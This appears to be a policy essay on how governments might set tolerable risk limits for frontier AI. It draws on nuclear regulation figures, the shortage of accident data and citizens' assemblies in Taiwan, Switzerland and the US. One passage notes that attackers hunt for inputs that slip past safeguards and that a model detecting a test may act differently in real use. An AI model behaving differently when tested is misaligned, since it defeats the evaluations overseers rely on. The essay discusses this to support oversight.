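A government could ask its AI institute for a similar document. The institute would have to say which harms the document covered, propose limits, explain them through comparisons with familiar risks, and publish the objections it received. Somebody would also need the power to enforce the limits. HSE's limits mattered because nobody could build a nuclear power station without a licence from HSE, and AISI has no such power.

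The nuclear figures themselves would be a poor starting point for AI. HSE designed its limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for the few people who live near a plant. If AI exposed all 8 billion people to that risk, 800,000 would die every year on average. Even the broadly acceptable level of 1 in a million would mean 8,000 deaths a year.

The limit also treats steady losses and one enormous disaster alike. By the superforecasters' figures, each person's yearly risk of dying in an AI catastrophe is about 1 in 13,500. That is within HSE's limit, even though the risk comes from a possible disaster that would kill more than a tenth of humanity.

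HSE needed a separate limit for large disasters and looked for one in existing practice. Safety improvements at Canvey Island, an industrial area on the Thames, had cut the yearly chance of an accident with more than 1,500 casualties to about 1 in 5,000. The Thames Barrier's designers had to keep the yearly chance of a tide overtopping it below 1 in 1,000. HSE concluded that a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 was perhaps the most society would tolerate for a major disaster, and that the aim should be less than 1 in 5,000. The superforecasters' estimate of a 2.13% chance of catastrophe by 2100 works out at about 1 in 3,500 a year, which is between those two figures, but the catastrophe they were forecasting would kill about 800 million people.

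A limit for AI would therefore have to get much stricter as the number of deaths rises, as the Dutch nuclear rule does. If we start from a 1 in 5,000 chance of 1,500 deaths, that rule would require the yearly chance of 800 million deaths to be below one in a quadrillion, and nobody could ever show that a model met that limit.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes an even more extreme version of the problem. If human extinction counts as infinitely bad, even a negligible chance of it makes the risk infinite, and no model could pass. The paper suggests requiring risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", the rule that HSE applied between its two limits for the public. That helps only if extinction is finitely bad, because no expense is excessive compared with an infinite loss. Somebody would still have to say how bad extinction is, or how small a chance of it we may ignore.

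### Why missing accident data matters

Nuclear engineers could estimate risk from records of how often pumps, valves and other parts had failed. They were less sure about human error and rare natural events, but HSE believed good design could keep these factors from raising the chance of a large release by as much as tenfold.

HSE was much more cautious about computers, and would not accept that complex safety software failed less than about once in every 10,000 times it had to act. Testers can't try every possible input, and a basic design fault may stay hidden for years. To be 95% confident of that rate from tests alone, engineers need about 30,000 realistic trials without a failure.

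The same number of trials would prove less for a frontier model, because attackers search for the rare inputs that get past the safeguards, and a model that detects a test may behave differently in ordinary use. There are also few past accidents to check an estimate against. Koessler and colleagues suggest collecting data on near misses and small harms, which is one more reason for companies to report incidents such as the Hugging Face hack.

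HSE insisted that modern plants have a second, simpler shutdown system that did not rely on the software, rather than waiting for better estimates of how often software fails. The nearest equivalent for AI would be controls that work even if the model misbehaves, such as a restricted internet connection and a reliable way to cut the model off. A first British document on tolerable AI risk could require such controls while stating that the probabilities are very uncertain.

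Few companies seem to be preparing for such a document. SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave at least one company 0% for consulting the public or regulators about acceptable risk. Ziosi and colleagues call the definition of acceptable risk an open problem, and want affected members of the public to work on it with developers, researchers and standards bodies. They don't include governments in this list, which is odd because Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate people to set the limit.

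### Surveys and consultations

A survey is the cheapest way to consult the public, and a good random sample can show how common an opinion is. But most respondents answer within seconds and hear no counterarguments. Frazier (2026), in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, warns that polls indicate only broadly how people would judge particular proposals. The Australian question about aviation had this limitation.

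A consultation attracts people who have thought about the subject, so it is a good way to find mistakes and new arguments. It can't show what most people think, because participants choose whether to respond, as the 45 people who answered the OECD's consultation did. Participants also need something specific to criticise, and nobody outside the process can properly comment on the American review criteria while they remain secret.

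### A thousand Americans and one company

Deliberation is meant to give a cross-section of the public time to think. In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public participation in technology, asked 1,000 Americans to complete a sentence about what they wanted from efforts to make AI safe. Participants repeatedly chose the more important of two possible endings, and they could also add their own.

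The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) reports that participants wrote all of the top five endings in the vote, though they had written only 44 of the 136 and the organisers had written the other 92. The winner was a wish for people to fully understand AI systems and not rely on them too much. Letting AI "run wild" without regulation came last. On average, endings about oversight, understanding and governance did better than those about any particular danger.

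That last result is hard to interpret because someone who fears hackers and someone who fears losing a job can both vote for oversight without agreeing on what it should prevent. The organisers also removed proposals they thought nobody could act on, including one that humankind should not be "dabbling in AI AT ALL". This kept the results practical but removed the strictest deployment limit from the vote.

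OpenAI had promised to consider the findings, and six participants discussed them with the company. It agreed that excessive reliance on AI needed more thorough evaluation, and described work it was already doing. Its published response announced no specific policy changes.

### Taiwan's assembly and the law that followed

A Taiwanese assembly was more clearly connected to policy. In March 2024 the government asked citizens how large online platforms should use AI to protect the reliability of information. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*, the organisers sent 200,000 text messages to random recipients, got 1,760 valid replies, and chose a group from these that matched the population by age, gender and region. Experts helped prepare the reading material, and on 23 March 447 people met online in 44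 small groups.

The participants disagreed about how far to trust companies to regulate themselves. Some wanted heavy fines, and one proposal was to suspend any AI system that undermined the reliability of information until it had passed a review. This deployment limit would put the burden of proof on the company once someone had found a problem. In April, companies discussed the results with the government and welcomed the idea of submitting their language models to its new AI testing centre.

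Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister at the time of the assembly, says that over 85% of participants were happy with the final set of policies and the rest could live with them, so the policies became law. The government proposed an anti-fraud act in May and parliament passed it in July. The act took effect on 31 July 2024, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs (2024). Tang reports that scam advertisements impersonating real people then fell by more than 94% within a year.

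The ministry is more cautious about the connection, saying only that the assembly's results would "correspond to" the draft act. The quick timing makes it plausible that the assembly helped, but a government already worried about fraud might have passed a similar law anyway. The fall in scams is evidence that the act worked, but it doesn't show that citizens shaped it.

Fewer than 1% of the people who received a message gave a valid reply. The organisers could correct for age and region, but not for respondents with an unusual interest in AI or politics. Fraud was also an easier subject than frontier AI, because participants had probably seen fake advertisements and almost nobody supported them.

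### Who turns up

The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) documents this selection problem unusually well. Organisers at EPFL and the University of Geneva invited 7,000 randomly chosen people in French-speaking Switzerland to fill in a questionnaire. 734 replied, and 177 of them were willing and able to attend for four days. These volunteers were more likely to have a degree than the other respondents and less likely to be on the political right. A weighted lottery then chose 40 people and corrected some of the imbalance.

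The assembly's 40 participants met in November 2025 and agreed on 20 proposals, including a federal AI office. They also wanted limits on AI's power to make decisions by itself. Universities ran the assembly, so they could publish the proposals but not carry them out.

In the questionnaire, 57% of respondents had high trust in universities and research institutes to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 42% for the Swiss authorities and 10% for technology companies. But when asked who should be mainly responsible for governing AI, 31% chose the Swiss government, the most common answer, and 17% chose independent bodies such as expert committees. Many people apparently trust scientists more than the government but still don't want scientists to be in charge.

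Other organisers have tried different formats. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* describes an assembly in Snohomish County, Washington, where 40 residents spent three weekends considering how their local government should use AI and approved 35 of more than 50 proposals. For the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 254 people discussed Colorado's AI law in October 2025, and the researchers compared them with control groups, which can help show whether discussion changed people's minds or opinion was changing anyway.

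### What to ask an assembly

These exercises covered subjects such as fraud, privacy and public services, and none required participants to decide how large a chance of disaster they would tolerate. An online essay, *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, argues that assemblies are very well suited to that question, and to reviewing afterwards whether officials acted properly. It would leave diagnosing technical incidents to specialists, because the work is urgent and may involve dangerous information. It suggests that citizens set limits in advance on what officials can do in an emergency. For instance, an assembly might decide that ministers may suspend a model for 30 days on strong suspicion but need firm evidence to go further.

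*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) proposes a global assembly independent of both AI companies and governments. They argue that companies and countries would all do better by slowing down together, but that each fears the others will race ahead. Testers who work for the companies and use the companies' own thresholds can't reassure a rival, but a representative assembly might be more credible. The argument depends on what the rivals want, because reassurance won't stop a government from racing if it would rather win than slow down together.

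The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* objects that research on AI and democracy has focused too much on random selection and deliberation, the methods that assemblies use, and notes that these ideas have inspired AI companies to fund such research. A company that pays for an assembly may influence which questions it considers, even if it doesn't interfere with the answers. Public funding would remove the company's influence, but a government can also choose convenient questions.

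Politicians and researchers are now asking governments to pay for citizens' assemblies on AI. An Irish parliamentary committee recommended one in June 2026, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports a similar recommendation to the British government, for a permanent assembly.

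A British assembly could start with a hard case, such as a model that would bring several vaccines forward by a year but raise the yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people from 1.0% to somewhere between 1.05% and 2%. Members could question the scientists about that range, hear from patients and people with weak immune systems, and then choose between releasing the model, limiting it to vetted laboratories and holding it back. They should also be free to reject all three. Their reasons would be at least as useful to a minister as the vote, because they would show whether members disagreed about the evidence or about how much risk to accept for earlier vaccines.
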